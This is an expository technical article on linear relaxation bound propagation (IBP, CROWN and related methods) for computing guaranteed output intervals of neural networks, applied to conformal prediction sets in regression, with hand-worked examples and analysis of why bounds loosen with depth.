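# Linear relaxation bound propagation for computing prediction sets in neural-network regression

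## Prediction sets in regression and why some cannot be written down

Linear relaxation based perturbation analysis (LiRPA) is a family of methods for computing guaranteed bounds on a neural network's output. The user specifies a region of inputs, usually a ball around one point, and the method returns lower and upper bounds that hold for every input in the region. LiRPA is commonly used to check whether an image classifier gives the same label to every image within a small distance of a given one. A newer use is in statistics, where some methods for attaching a margin of error to a network's prediction define the plausible outputs as everything the network can produce from points in a ball. That set has no usable formula, but LiRPA can compute an interval that provably contains it.

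A regression network f might take a few facts about an office building (floor area, age, local climate) and return one number, its predicted yearly electricity use in gigawatt-hours. That number alone doesn't show how far off the prediction might be. A prediction set conveys this uncertainty by giving a set of output values, usually an interval in one dimension, that is meant to contain the true output with a stated probability. The probability that the set contains the true output is its coverage, and 90% is a common target. Coverage cannot be the only goal, because an interval from minus infinity to infinity always contains the true output. Length also matters, since a shorter interval is more useful than a longer one if both have the right coverage. *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression* (Lei, G'Sell and colleagues, 2016) treats length as the measure of statistical accuracy.

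### Split conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction constructs prediction intervals with a coverage guarantee from any fitted model, accurate or not. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, trace it to work by Papadopoulos and colleagues in 2002.

1. Divide the data into a training part and a calibration part, and fit f on the training part only.
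2. For each of the n calibration points, compute a nonconformity score, a number that measures how badly an output fits the model's prediction for an input. The simplest score is the absolute residual |y − f(x)|.
3. Sort the scores and take the one at rank ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉. Here α is the tolerated error rate, 0.1 for 90% coverage, and the brackets mean rounding up. Call this score q.
4. For a new input x, return the interval from f(x) − q to f(x) + q.

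Calibration uses separate data because a network fits its training data too closely, so residuals on those points would be misleadingly small. *On Optimal Data Splitting for Split Conformal Prediction* (2026) describes how using more points for training makes the model more accurate but leaves fewer for calibration, which moves the coverage further from its target.

Suppose nine calibration buildings have sorted residuals of 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 0.9, 1.1, 1.4, 1.8 and 3.1. The rank is 10 × 0.9 = 9, so q is the largest residual, 3.1. If the network predicts 7.0 for a new building, the interval runs from 3.9 to 10.1.

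That interval contains the true value nine times in ten as long as the nine calibration buildings and the new one are exchangeable, meaning their joint distribution stays the same under any reordering. The new building's residual is then equally likely to take any of the ten possible ranks (leaving ties aside). It is the largest with probability 1/10, and otherwise it is at most 3.1, so the true value falls inside the interval. Independent draws from a single distribution are exchangeable, and so are draws without replacement from a fixed pool, but a new building from a different climate is not exchangeable with the old ones.

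The "+1" in the rank is the finite-sample correction, which matters when n is small. With ten scores, a naive 90% quantile would be the ninth smallest, which by the same ranking argument gives coverage of only 9/11, about 82%. The corrected rank is ⌈9.9⌉ = 10. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) gives the minimum number of scores as n ≥ (1 − α)/α, which is nine for 90% coverage. With eight scores the corrected rank is 9, but there is no ninth score, so the interval becomes infinite. If the scores have a continuous joint distribution, coverage exceeds the target by at most 1/(n + 1), so the excess is small when the calibration set is large.

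### What the 90% is an average over

The guarantee is an average over random draws of the calibration set, so any one set may give higher or lower coverage. For independent data with continuously distributed scores, the coverage from a particular calibration set follows a beta distribution centred near the target. With nine scores the spread is wide, and about 13% of calibration sets produce intervals that cover fewer than 80% of future buildings. With 999 scores the standard deviation of the coverage falls to about one percentage point.

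The coverage guarantee also averages over inputs, which is harder to repair. If four fifths of the buildings are ordinary offices and one fifth are laboratories with erratic consumption, coverage of 99% on the offices and 54% on the laboratories still averages to 90%. The plain method is prone to this imbalance because q is the same for every input. Every interval therefore has the same length, 6.2 in the example, which is more than the offices need and too little for the laboratories.

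Without assumptions about the data, no procedure can usefully guarantee 90% coverage at every input separately. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that if a procedure gives this guarantee for every possible data distribution, then with continuously distributed inputs it must return a set of infinite length at least 90% of the time. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) reviews the same impossibility. When the inputs fall into a few known groups, using a separate quantile for each group guarantees 90% coverage within each one. Otherwise, the realistic aim is to keep the guarantee on average over inputs and let the set's length vary sensibly from input to input.

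The ranking argument does not require the score to be an absolute residual, so the guarantee holds for any score s(x, y) that the user fixes before looking at the calibration data. The prediction set is all y with s(x, y) ≤ q. For instance, dividing the residual by an estimate σ(x) of the noise at x gives the interval f(x) ± q·σ(x), which is longer where the data are noisier. This interval has an explicit formula, but for some other scores the set is well defined and has no such formula.

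### Two sets defined by a ball

A deep network computes internal features in its early layers, and its last layers, the prediction head g, map those features to the output. Teng, Wen and colleagues (2022), in *Predictive Inference with Feature Conformal Prediction*, calibrate in the space of features, and their method (Feature CP) yields a feature radius Q in place of the output margin q. For a new input with features v̂, the prediction set is everything the head can produce from the ball of that radius:

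{ g(v) : ‖v − v̂‖ ≤ Q }

Every input gets a ball of the same size, which the head maps to a long interval where it is steep and a short one where it is nearly flat. The head is usually highly nonlinear, which makes the exact set "hard to represent explicitly", as Teng and colleagues put it.

A ball also appears when someone may have tampered with the test input. Tampering breaks exchangeability, so the coverage guarantee no longer holds. *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (Jeary, Hosseini et al., 2024) assumes that tampering moves the input by at most a distance ε. The clean input then lies in the ball of radius ε around the observed one, and the interval has to allow for every output the whole network can produce on that ball. The user chooses ε as an assumption about the attacker, whereas Q is computed from the calibration data.

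In either case, the goal is to find the image of the ball, the exact set of outputs the network produces as its input or features range over the ball. The network is continuous, so if it has a single output, it maps the closed ball to a closed interval. The endpoints of this interval are the minimum and maximum of the network over the ball, which are hard to find.

The network can reach its smallest or largest output inside the ball, so evaluating it only at the edge is not enough. Most of the relevant theory concerns networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which compute ReLU(z) = max(0, z). For example, the small head g(v) = ReLU(v) + ReLU(−v) equals the absolute value of v. When v ranges from −1 to 2, the endpoints give outputs of 1 and 2, but the minimum is 0, at v = 0. A plot would show this with one feature, but several hundred features cannot be plotted, and a search can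 stop at a local minimum or maximum that is not the global one.

### Why the exact minimum and maximum are out of reach

A ReLU network is piecewise linear. Each piece is a region of the input space where every ReLU's input keeps the same sign, and a linear program can find the network's minimum and maximum over the part of a box that lies in that region. The difficulty is that there may be too many pieces to check, since k ReLUs allow up to 2ᵏ on-off patterns.

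Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, analyse the obvious algorithm, which lists all the pieces and solves a linear program on each. For a network with d inputs and L hidden layers of at most n neurons, the number of pieces grows like n to the power L·d in the worst case. With two hidden layers of 64 neurons, this figure is 4,096 for a single input, which is small, but about 8 × 10²⁸ for eight inputs.

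A cleverer algorithm almost certainly could not avoid the list in general, because the problem is NP-hard, meaning that a fast method for it would yield fast methods for a large class of problems for which nobody has one. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) proves this for the question of whether some permitted input leads to an output in a given range. An example from Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, shows where the difficulty comes from. It uses the Max-Cut problem, which is to divide a graph's vertices into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between the groups. Each vertex i has an input xᵢ between 0 and 1, and for each edge between vertices i and j, two ReLUs together compute |xᵢ − xⱼ|. The network's output is the sum of these values over all edges, so its maximum is the number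 of edges between the groups in the best division.

With the other inputs fixed, this sum is a convex function of any one input, so moving that input to 0 or 1, whichever gives the larger output, never lowers the output. Some maximum therefore has every input at 0 or 1, where the output is the number of edges between the two groups. For a triangle the maximum is 2, because no division into two groups separates all three pairs. The network has one hidden layer, and the region is a box, which is a ball when distance is measured as the largest change in any coordinate. A fast algorithm for finding the exact maximum of such networks would therefore also solve Max-Cut quickly, and Max-Cut is NP-hard.

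Froese and colleagues prove that even approximating the maximum of a ReLU network within any multiplicative factor is NP-hard, and *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (2020) gives a similar result for a network's output range. Adding a little randomness to the weights does not guarantee an easier problem. Soltanalian added small random noise to every weight and showed that, under a standard assumption, no exact method runs in expected polynomial time on all the resulting networks. That result concerns the worst networks an adversary could choose, and ordinary trained networks may well be easier.

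### Outer and inner approximations

When a prediction set cannot be written down exactly, it can still be approximated with an error in a known direction. An outer approximation is a simpler set that provably contains the exact set, while an inner approximation lies inside it. *UR4NNV* (2024), a method for verifying networks, uses inner approximations because when an outer approximation overlaps a forbidden region, the user cannot tell whether the network's outputs can reach that region or the overlap is only approximation error.

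In the absolute-value example, the exact image is [0, 2], and [−0.5, 2.5] is an outer approximation. Sampling the points −1, 0.5 and 2 gives outputs of 1, 0.5 and 2. The resulting inner approximation, [0.5, 2], misses a quarter of the true range. More samples would help here, but in high dimensions no practical number of them can certify that no output lies outside the sampled range.

In *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019) call a method sound if a property holds whenever the method reports that it does. They call it complete if it also always reaches a verdict and never reports a violation when the property holds. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (2026) defines the terms for sets of outputs. A sound method's reported set includes every output the network can produce, and a complete method's set includes no output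 the network cannot produce. For an interval, a sound lower bound is at or below the true minimum, and a sound upper bound is at or above the true maximum. A complete method returns the exact minimum and maximum. LiRPA on its own is sound but incomplete.

Soundness is the property that matters for prediction sets, because a larger set contains the true output at least as often as a smaller set inside it. If the exact image of the calibrated ball has 90% coverage, every outer approximation has at least 90% coverage. An inner approximation may have less, because the true output may lie in the part it leaves out. Hong and Nasreddine (2026), in *On some practical challenges of conformal prediction*, make the same point about a version of conformal prediction that tests candidate outputs one at a time. A computer can test only a grid of candidates, and the resulting set may not have the coverage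 guarantee of the exact set, whereas any superset of the exact set does.

The disadvantage of an outer approximation is its extra length. If the exact interval is 4 units long and the outer approximation is 6, the user gets an interval 50% longer than the calibration requires, and the extra coverage is of little use to someone who asked for 90%. Worse, the user normally does not know the exact length. Hong and Nasreddine raise this as the drawback of supersets, since nobody can say how conservative they are, especially with a small sample. An inner approximation helps because the true endpoints must lie between the inner and outer ones.

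An interval built this way combines a deterministic guarantee with a statistical one. Suppose LiRPA returns the interval from 4.1 to 9.8 for the image of a calibrated feature ball. Then no point in that ball can lead the head to an output outside those limits, whatever the data look like. The guarantee that the interval contains the building's real consumption is only statistical, and up to one building in ten may fall outside. If the next building comes from another climate, the bounds on the ball's image still hold, but the 90% coverage is no longer guaranteed. If the code that computes the bounds has an error, the interval may be too short even when the buildings are exchangeable.

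## How linear bounds are carried through a network

LiRPA bounds the network's output between two linear functions of the input, one at or above the output everywhere in the ball and the other at or below it. A single formula gives the maximum and minimum of a linear function over a ball, so the maximum of the upper function and the minimum of the lower one form a sound interval for the output. The main task is to construct the two functions, which LiRPA does layer by layer.

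A prediction head with two features and two ReLUs is small enough to do every step by hand:

z₁ = v₁ + v₂
z₂ = v₁ − v₂
y = ReLU(z₁) − ReLU(z₂)

Suppose the test point has features (0.5, 0) and the ball around it has radius 1 in the maximum norm, which measures the largest change in any coordinate. The ball is then a square, with v₁ between −0.5 and 1.5 and v₂ between −1 and 1.

The exact range of y over this square is [−2, 2]. A ReLU's output never changes by more than its input does, so |y| ≤ |z₁ − z₂| = 2|v₂| ≤ 2. The point (1, 1) gives y = 2, and (1, −1) gives y = −2. The exact range of a larger network can't be found this way, but here it shows how much wider each method's interval is than it needs to be.

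### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) is the simplest sound method. It computes a lower and an upper bound on each neuron's value, layer by layer from input to output.

Take a linear layer z = Wa + b whose inputs aⱼ lie between lⱼ and uⱼ. To make zᵢ as large as possible, set each input to its upper end where its weight is positive and to its lower end where its weight is negative:

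upper bound of zᵢ = bᵢ + Σ Wᵢⱼuⱼ (positive weights) + Σ Wᵢⱼlⱼ (negative weights)

The lower bound swaps uⱼ and lⱼ. A ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so it maps an input range [l, u] to the output range [ReLU(l), ReLU(u)]. The same rule applies to any other activation function that never decreases, such as the sigmoid.

In the example, z₁ ranges from −0.5 − 1 = −1.5, when both features are smallest, to 1.5 + 1 = 2.5, when both are largest. z₂ has the same range, because v₂ runs from −1 to 1 and subtracting it gives the same bounds as adding it. Each ReLU output lies in [0, 2.5]. The output y is the first ReLU output minus the second, so IBP gives [−2.5, 2.5], which is a quarter longer than the exact range.

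The upper end is too high because y = 2.5 would require z₁ = 2.5 and z₂ ≤ 0 at the same point. The only point with z₁ = 2.5 is the corner (1.5, 1), where z₂ is 0.5 and y is 2. More generally, *TorchLean* (2026) attributes IBP's looseness to the fact that plain intervals do not track correlations between neurons, and says the error can grow considerably as linear layers repeatedly mix the neurons.

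Moving the centre of the square to (3, 0) makes the loss of precision clearer. Both z₁ and z₂ now range over [1, 5], so neither ReLU has any effect and the network is linear on the whole square, with y = z₁ − z₂ = 2v₂. The exact range of y is still [−2, 2], but IBP returns [−4, 4], which is twice as long, because it treats the two neurons as if they could vary independently.

IBP is very cheap in return. It computes two values per neuron where an ordinary evaluation of the network computes one.

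### Relaxing one ReLU

To keep track of the correlations, a method has to express each neuron in terms of the inputs instead of reducing it to two numbers. Linear layers allow this exactly, since a linear function of a linear function is linear. ReLUs are the obstacle, and how much of an obstacle depends on the range [l, u] of the ReLU's input z over the ball:

- If u ≤ 0, the output is always 0.
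- If l ≥ 0, the output is always z.
- If l < 0 < u, the ReLU bends somewhere inside the range, and no single linear function describes it.

A ReLU neuron is unstable if its input can be either negative or positive within the ball. Lyu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, found that more than 95% of the neurons in a normally trained network were unstable, though the share depends on the size of the ball.

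For an unstable neuron, LiRPA replaces the ReLU with two straight lines that enclose it. The upper line is the chord that joins the two ends of the graph, (l, 0) and (u, u):

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

The ReLU is convex, so its graph never rises above this chord. The chord is also the tightest linear upper bound, because it touches the graph at both ends and any lower line would fall below the graph at one or both of them.

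The lower line passes through the origin with a slope α between 0 and 1:

ReLU(z) ≥ αz

Every such slope gives a valid bound, because αz is at most z for positive z and at most 0 for negative z. No single slope is best, however, since a steeper line is closer to the ReLU for positive z but further from it for negative z.

*Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN, which sets the lower line's slope α to 1 if u ≥ |l| and to 0 otherwise. This choice minimises the area between the lower line and the ReLU, which is (1 − α)u²/2 on the positive side plus αl²/2 on the negative side. The total area is linear in α, so its minimum is either u²/2, at α = 0, or l²/2, at α = 1.

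An earlier method, Fast-Lin, gave the lower line the same slope as the chord. Zhang and colleagues compared Fast-Lin with CROWN on image classifiers of four and seven layers, with 1,024 neurons per layer. They measured the largest radius within which each method could prove that the label does not change. CROWN's rule increased this radius by 19 to 26% but took roughly twice the computing time.

In the two-neuron example, both ReLUs have l = −1.5 and u = 2.5. The chord is 0.625(z + 1.5), or 0.625z + 0.9375. Since 2.5 is greater than 1.5, CROWN's rule sets α = 1, so the lower line is z. The area between this line and the ReLU is 1.125, compared with 3.125 for the horizontal line at 0.

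### The backward pass

CROWN combines these lines by starting at the output and working back to the input. To find an upper bound on the output:

1. Write the output as a linear function of the ReLU outputs in the last hidden layer.
2. Replace each ReLU with a line. Use the chord if the ReLU's coefficient is positive, and the lower line αz if it is negative.
3. Substitute the formula for z in terms of the layer before, z = Wa + b.
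4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until only the network's inputs remain.

An upper bound on the output must never fall below the true value, so the formula can safely overestimate a ReLU with a positive coefficient and underestimate one with a negative coefficient. For a lower bound on the output, the upper and lower lines swap roles.

In the example, y adds the first ReLU and subtracts the second, so the upper bound uses the chord for the first and the lower line for the second:

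y ≤ (0.625z₁ + 0.9375) − z₂
= 0.625(v₁ + v₂) + 0.9375 − (v₁ − v₂)
= −0.375v₁ + 1.625v₂ + 0.9375

The lower bound uses the lower line for the first and the chord for the second:

y ≥ z₁ − (0.625z₂ + 0.9375)
= 0.375v₁ + 1.625v₂ − 0.9375

Each replacement preserves the inequality, so the final linear functions bound the output at every point of the ball, however many layers the network has. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Fast and Complete* that the bounds remain correct for any slope α from 0 to 1 at each unstable neuron. Step 3 adds no error because the relaxations are exact at linear layers and inexact only at nonlinear ones (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026, *Closing the Loop*).

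With the centre at (3, 0), both ReLUs are stable and each equals its input, so the backward pass uses no relaxation and gives y = z₁ − z₂ = 2v₂. The v₁ terms cancel, which IBP cannot reproduce, and the resulting range [−2, 2] is exact.

DeepPoly, published in 2019 by Singh and colleagues, uses the same kind of backward substitution. The documentation for the auto_LiRPA library lists CROWN and DeepPoly as one algorithm, and papers on LiRPA usually cite them together.

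### From a linear function to a number

The backward pass ends with a linear function aᵀv + b. Over a ball of radius r around v̂, its largest and smallest values are

aᵀv̂ + b ± r‖a‖*

where ‖a‖* is the dual norm of the coefficients. The first part is the function's value at the centre, and the second is the most that any move of length r can change it. Which norm to use depends on how the ball measures distance:

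| Ball | Dual norm of a | For a = (3, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum norm | Sum of the absolute coefficients | 7 |
| Euclidean norm | Euclidean length of a | 5 |
| Sum of absolute changes | Largest absolute coefficient | 4 |

In a maximum-norm ball, every coordinate can move by r in whichever direction raises the function, so the largest increase is r times the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. In a Euclidean ball, the best move is along the coefficient vector a. If the ball limits the sum of the absolute changes, the best move changes only the coordinate whose coefficient is largest in absolute value. These are cases of Hölder's inequality, which pairs the p-norm with the q-norm where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

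Some point of the ball always attains these values, so this step does not loosen the bounds, and LiRPA can work with a Euclidean ball directly. Enclosing the ball in a box first would replace the Euclidean length of the coefficient vector a with the sum of the absolute values of its entries, which can be up to 16 times as large with 256 features.

In the example, the upper function is −0.375v₁ + 1.625v₂ + 0.9375. Its value at the centre (0.5, 0) is −0.1875 + 0.9375 = 0.75. The ball uses the maximum norm, so the dual norm of the coefficients is 0.375 + 1.625 = 2, and the upper bound on y is 0.75 + 2 = 2.75. The lower bound, from the lower function, is −0.75 − 2 = −2.75, so CROWN's interval is [−2.75, 2.75].

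### Why CROWN gives the longer interval here

CROWN's interval is 10% longer than IBP's [−2.5, 2.5], although CROWN tracks the correlations and IBP does not. CROWN's upper function reaches 2.75 at the corner (−0.5, 1), where z₁ = 0.5, z₂ = −1.5 and the network's true output is only 0.5. The chord puts the first ReLU at 1.25 instead of 0.5, which raises the bound by 0.75. The lower line puts the second ReLU at −1.5 instead of 0, which raises the bound by another 1.5 because the formula subtracts this ReLU.

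IBP avoids the larger error because its lower bound on a ReLU's output is never negative. In this example, that advantage outweighs the looseness that comes from ignoring the correlation between z₁ and z₂.

CROWN's slope rule minimises an area, so it does not prevent the problem. This area measures the error over the neuron's whole range, but the final bound depends on the error at one corner of the ball. Lyu and colleagues describe the rule as an intuition without a guarantee and show exactly when a guarantee is available.

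IBP is a special case of CROWN in which both lines are horizontal, with the lower at ReLU(l) and the upper at ReLU(u). *Fastened CROWN* (2019) shows that replacing a line with one that is at least as tight over the neuron's whole range never worsens CROWN's bounds. The chord is never above IBP's upper line at u, so it always meets this condition. The lower line meets it if α = 0, because it then coincides with IBP's lower line at 0. If α = 1, the lower line is above IBP's for positive z and below it for negative z, so the guarantee does not apply.

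With α = 0 in the example, the upper function becomes 0.625v₁ + 0.625v₂ + 0.9375. Its value at the centre and the dual norm of its coefficients are both 1.25, so the bound is 2.5, the same as IBP's.

Using α = 0 everywhere would be a poor general rule, though. For a neuron with range [−0.1, 5], the horizontal line is off by up to 5 at the upper end, while the line z is never off by more than 0.1. Lyu and colleagues tested a normally trained classifier of handwritten digits and found that the area rule usually gave tighter bounds than the rule with the guarantee. A slope between 0 and 1 can give tighter bounds than either 0 or 1, and α-CROWN searches for such slopes by gradient steps.

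The area rule fails much more badly on networks trained with IBP. This training penalises loose IBP bounds to make the finished network easy to certify. *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2019) tracked the bounds during training. Bounds from CROWN-IBP, which uses IBP for the hidden layers and one backward pass for the output, were much tighter than IBP bounds at first, but the difference shrank almost to zero as the network adapted to IBP.

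Lyu and colleagues then tested a network trained this way on 100 small colour photographs. They counted the images for which each method could not prove that the label was stable:

| Method | Images without a proof |
|---|---|
| IBP | 70.1% |
| CROWN-IBP with the area rule | 85.7% |
| CROWN-IBP with lines never looser than IBP's | 70.0% |

A user who does not know in advance which method will give the tighter interval can run both and intersect the results. Both intervals contain the exact range, so their intersection does too. In the example with the centre at (0.5, 0), the intersection is IBP's interval, [−2.5, 2.5]. With the centre at (3, 0), it is CROWN's interval, [−2, 2]. Running IBP alongside CROWN adds very little computation.

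### Where the hidden-layer ranges come from

Constructing the chord for each unstable neuron requires the lower and upper bounds, l and u, on its input z. These were easy to find in the two-neuron example because it had only one hidden layer. Each z in the first layer is a linear function of the network's inputs, so the dual-norm formula gives its exact range. The ranges are harder to find in deeper layers because their inputs have already passed through ReLUs.

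To find the range of each hidden neuron, CROWN treats the neuron as if it were the output. For a neuron in the second layer, it runs a backward pass from that neuron to the input, using the first layer's ranges to draw the lines that bound the activation functions. It then uses the ranges of the first two layers to bound the third layer, and so on up to the output. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) calls this recursion the simplest and tightest way to get the ranges.

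The hidden ranges can be computed in other ways, because any valid range will do. If a range is wider than necessary, the chord lies higher and the final interval is longer but still sound. One option that takes less computation is to get all the hidden ranges from IBP and run a single backward pass for the output, as CROWN-IBP does. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (Xu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) describes another, a forward mode that moves from input to output like IBP but carries two linear functions of the input for each neuron instead of two numbers.

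Xu, Shi and colleagues compare the methods on a network with two hidden layers:

s₁ = 2v₁ + v₂ and s₂ = −3v₁ + 4v₂
t₁ = 4ReLU(s₁) − 2ReLU(s₂) and t₂ = 2ReLU(s₁) + ReLU(s₂)
y = −2ReLU(t₁) + ReLU(t₂)

The centre is (0, 1), the maximum-norm radius is 2, and every unstable neuron has a lower line with slope 0. Checking the linear pieces by hand gives the exact range, about [−33, 18.9].

| Method | Interval for y |
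|---|---|
| IBP | [−56, 32] |
| Forward mode | [−56, 24.3] |
| Backward mode | [−42, 24.3] |

The lower ends differ because ReLU(s₁) affects y through both t₁ and t₂. After the backward pass has relaxed the last layer, the lower bound contains −3.5ReLU(s₁) from t₁ and +2ReLU(s₁) from t₂. The backward pass adds these to get −1.5ReLU(s₁) before replacing the ReLU with a line. Forward mode has to bound t₁ and t₂ separately, before the output layer combines them. It therefore replaces ReLU(s₁) with the chord in one term and with 0 in the other, even though ReLU(s₁) has only one value for any given input.

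The same network shows why intersecting with IBP is useful at hidden layers as well as at the output. The neuron t₂ is a sum of ReLUs with positive weights, so it cannot be negative, and IBP gives it the range [0, 32]. CROWN with its usual slope rule gives [−8, 24.3]. On its own, CROWN would treat t₂ as unstable and relax a ReLU that needs no relaxation. The intersection is [0, 24.3], which is shorter than either range and shows that the neuron is stable.

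In *On the tightness of linear relaxation based robustness certification methods*, Tang (2022) builds this into an algorithm called IBP-Lin. At each layer, it computes one range with IBP and another from linear bounds, then keeps the larger lower end and the smaller upper end before moving on, so the extra computation can never make a layer's range worse. IBP and CROWN-style methods are special cases that differ in how many layers back each linear bound reaches.

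### What it costs

A single backward pass takes about as long as computing a gradient, according to Li and colleagues, but CROWN runs one for every neuron. For a network of m layers with n neurons each, a pass from one neuron in layer k goes through k weight matrices of n² entries, so bounding the whole layer takes about kn³ operations. The total over all layers is of order m²n³. Evaluating the network once takes on the order of mn² operations, so CROWN requires roughly as much computation as one evaluation per neuron.

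Lyu and colleagues timed the methods on a digit classifier, using a single graphics card. Their forward method closely resembles the forward mode of Xu, Shi and colleagues.

| Method | Approximate number of passes | Time per image |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | One, with two numbers per neuron | 0.006 s |
| CROWN-IBP | One per output | 0.011 s |
| Forward linear bounds | One per input dimension | 0.027 s |
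| CROWN | One per neuron | 0.25 s |

CROWN-IBP suits single-output regression well, since it needs only one backward pass for each end of the interval. Full CROWN is also practical for a small prediction head. A head with two hidden layers of 64 neurons each has only 129 values to bound, and a graphics card can process all the neurons in a layer at once. In 2018, Zhang and colleagues could already bound a network of more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core.

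Memory can limit CROWN before running time does, because CROWN stores a matrix of coefficients between pairs of layers. These matrices are large in convolutional networks for images, which have very wide layers. Lyu and colleagues needed more than 12 gigabytes to bound the output of a four-layer network for one small photograph. Memory use is a bigger problem when the ball is in the input space of a whole image model than when it surrounds the features just before the last few layers.

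Methods that compute the exact minimum and maximum need hidden-layer ranges too. Mixed-integer programming, for example, represents each ReLU with a binary variable and uses l and u in its constraints. *Scaling Mixed-Integer Programming for Certification of Neural Network Controllers Using Bounds Tightening* (2024) reports that most such studies take these ranges from IBP because it is simple.

### Smooth activations and general networks

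The backward pass works for any activation function that two straight lines can enclose over a known range. Zhang and colleagues give the lines for the sigmoid, the hyperbolic tangent and the arctangent. All three are S-shaped, curving upward for negative inputs and downward for positive ones.

If the whole range is positive, the chord lies below the curve and any tangent lies above it, so the chord serves as the lower line and a tangent as the upper line. If the whole range is negative, these roles are reversed. If the range includes zero, the upper line starts at the left end of the curve and touches the curve at a point further right, which a binary search can find. The lower line starts at the right end and touches the curve at a point further left, found the same way. If the search finds no such point inside the range, the chord replaces that line. These activations added only about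 20% to the computing time in Zhang and colleagues' experiments.

Some networks also multiply two computed quantities, as the attention layers of a Transformer do. If x is at least l_x and y is at least l_y, then (x − l_x)(y − l_y) cannot be negative. Multiplying this out gives a linear lower bound on the product:

xy ≥ l_y·x + l_x·y − l_x·l_y

The other combinations of lower and upper ends give a second lower bound and two upper bounds. Li and colleagues use these four bounds for products and also list support for convolutions, division, softmax and trigonometric functions.

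Many modern networks have branches. In a residual network, for instance, a layer's output goes to the next layer and also skips ahead to a later one. Xu, Shi and colleagues extended the backward pass to any computation graph, meaning any network of elementary operations without loops. When several later operations use the same value, the algorithm processes all of them first, adds up the coefficients they send back, and then relaxes the operation that produced the value. It follows the same order as backpropagation, the standard way to compute gradients, but sends back the coefficients of linear bounds instead of derivatives.

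Their library, auto_LiRPA, applies this to PyTorch models. The user writes only the ordinary forward computation, and the library derives bounds for any value in the graph. It includes IBP, forward mode, CROWN and the hybrids, so the user can switch between them without deriving anything new.

*TorchLean* guards against errors in such software by defining IBP and CROWN in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and by checking intervals that other programs produce. The checker recomputes the bounds and accepts a claimed interval that is wider than its own, but rejects a narrower one unless it can prove that the narrower interval is valid.

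## Why the bounds loosen on deep networks

The relaxation gap is the difference between a certified bound and the true extreme value. It was small for the two-neuron head, where even CROWN's longer interval, [−2.75, 2.75], extended only 0.75 past each end of the exact range. On a deep network, the same methods can return an interval hundreds of times longer than the exact range. IBP and CROWN lose precision for different reasons, but both lose more as depth increases.

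### Correlations that IBP discards

Consider a network with no activation functions, in which every layer rotates two numbers by 45 degrees:

new v₁ = (v₁ − v₂)/√2
new v₂ = (v₁ + v₂)/√2

If two layers each rotate their input by 45 degrees and both inputs lie between −1 and 1, each output of the first layer lies between −√2 and √2. Interval bound propagation (IBP) finds exactly this range. However, the output pairs that can occur form a tilted square, which fills only half of the box that IBP passes to the second layer. The second layer rotates the whole box, including corners that no input can produce, so IBP's half-width grows to 2. The true half-width is 1, because the two rotations make a quarter turn, which maps the original square onto itself.

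IBP's box grows by a factor of √2 at every layer. After ten layers it is [−32, 32] in each coordinate, while the exact range is [−1, 1]. CROWN multiplies the ten rotations together before it computes a range, so its result is exact.

*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) derives the general rule for networks without activation functions. The exact half-widths are found by multiplying the weight matrices before taking absolute values, so that positive and negative terms can cancel. IBP takes absolute values at each layer, so nothing cancels. In a two-layer network, the results agree only if all paths between each input and output contribute with the same sign.

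The tightness of IBP is the exact interval's length divided by the length of IBP's interval, so a tightness of 1 means that IBP is exact. With independent Gaussian weights, a two-layer linear network with d hidden neurons has a tightness of about √(π/(2d)), which is 0.056 for 500 neurons. For L layers, the tightness is at most the two-layer value raised to the power ⌊L/2⌋. A six-layer network with 64 neurons in each hidden layer has a tightness of at most 0.157³, or about 0.004, so IBP's interval is typically at least 260 times too long. Adding ReLUs to a wide two-layer network raises the tightness by only about 41%.

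### The gap at each unstable ReLU

Linear bounds are exact on all of those networks and lose precision only at unstable neurons. The chord is furthest from the ReLU at z = 0, where the ReLU is 0 and the chord is at

−lu/(u − l)

For a ReLU with input range [−w, w], the chord is at most w/2 above the function. A lower line parallel to the chord has the same maximum error, at both ends of the range. The maximum error at a neuron is therefore proportional to the width of its range, which lets errors build up from layer to layer.

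A chain of layers that each compute ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) shows the effect. This expression always equals x, so if the input lies in [−1, 1], the exact range stays at [−1, 1] however long the chain is. Suppose the bounds computed so far put the input of some layer in [−w, w], and the lower lines are parallel to the chords, as in Fast-Lin:

1. Each ReLU lies between z/2 and z/2 + w/2.
2. The difference of the two ReLUs therefore lies between x − w/2 and x + w/2.
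3. Since x itself can be anywhere in [−w, w], the next layer's range is [−1.5w, 1.5w].

The half-width grows by 50% at each layer, reaching about 58 after ten layers. Because u equals |l|, CROWN's area rule sets the slope of the lower line to 1, which doubles the half-width at each layer, to 1,024 after ten.

IBP is exact on this chain, so intersecting the linear bounds with IBP's would make them exact too. But both methods become loose if the chain carries two numbers instead of one and rotates them by 45 degrees after each layer. After ten layers, the exact half-width is 1, IBP gives 32, and linear bounds with parallel lines give 156. Intersecting the two sets of bounds at every layer still gives 32.

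A similar calculation applies to ordinary layers. Let s be the sum of the absolute weights entering a neuron, and suppose every ReLU feeding it has the input range [−w, w]. With parallel lines, the relaxation lets each ReLU's output vary by w/4 on either side of a linear function, so these new errors alone give the next neuron a half-width of at least s·w/4. If s is greater than 4 and the ranges stay centred on zero, the computed half-widths grow geometrically, even if the true ranges do not.

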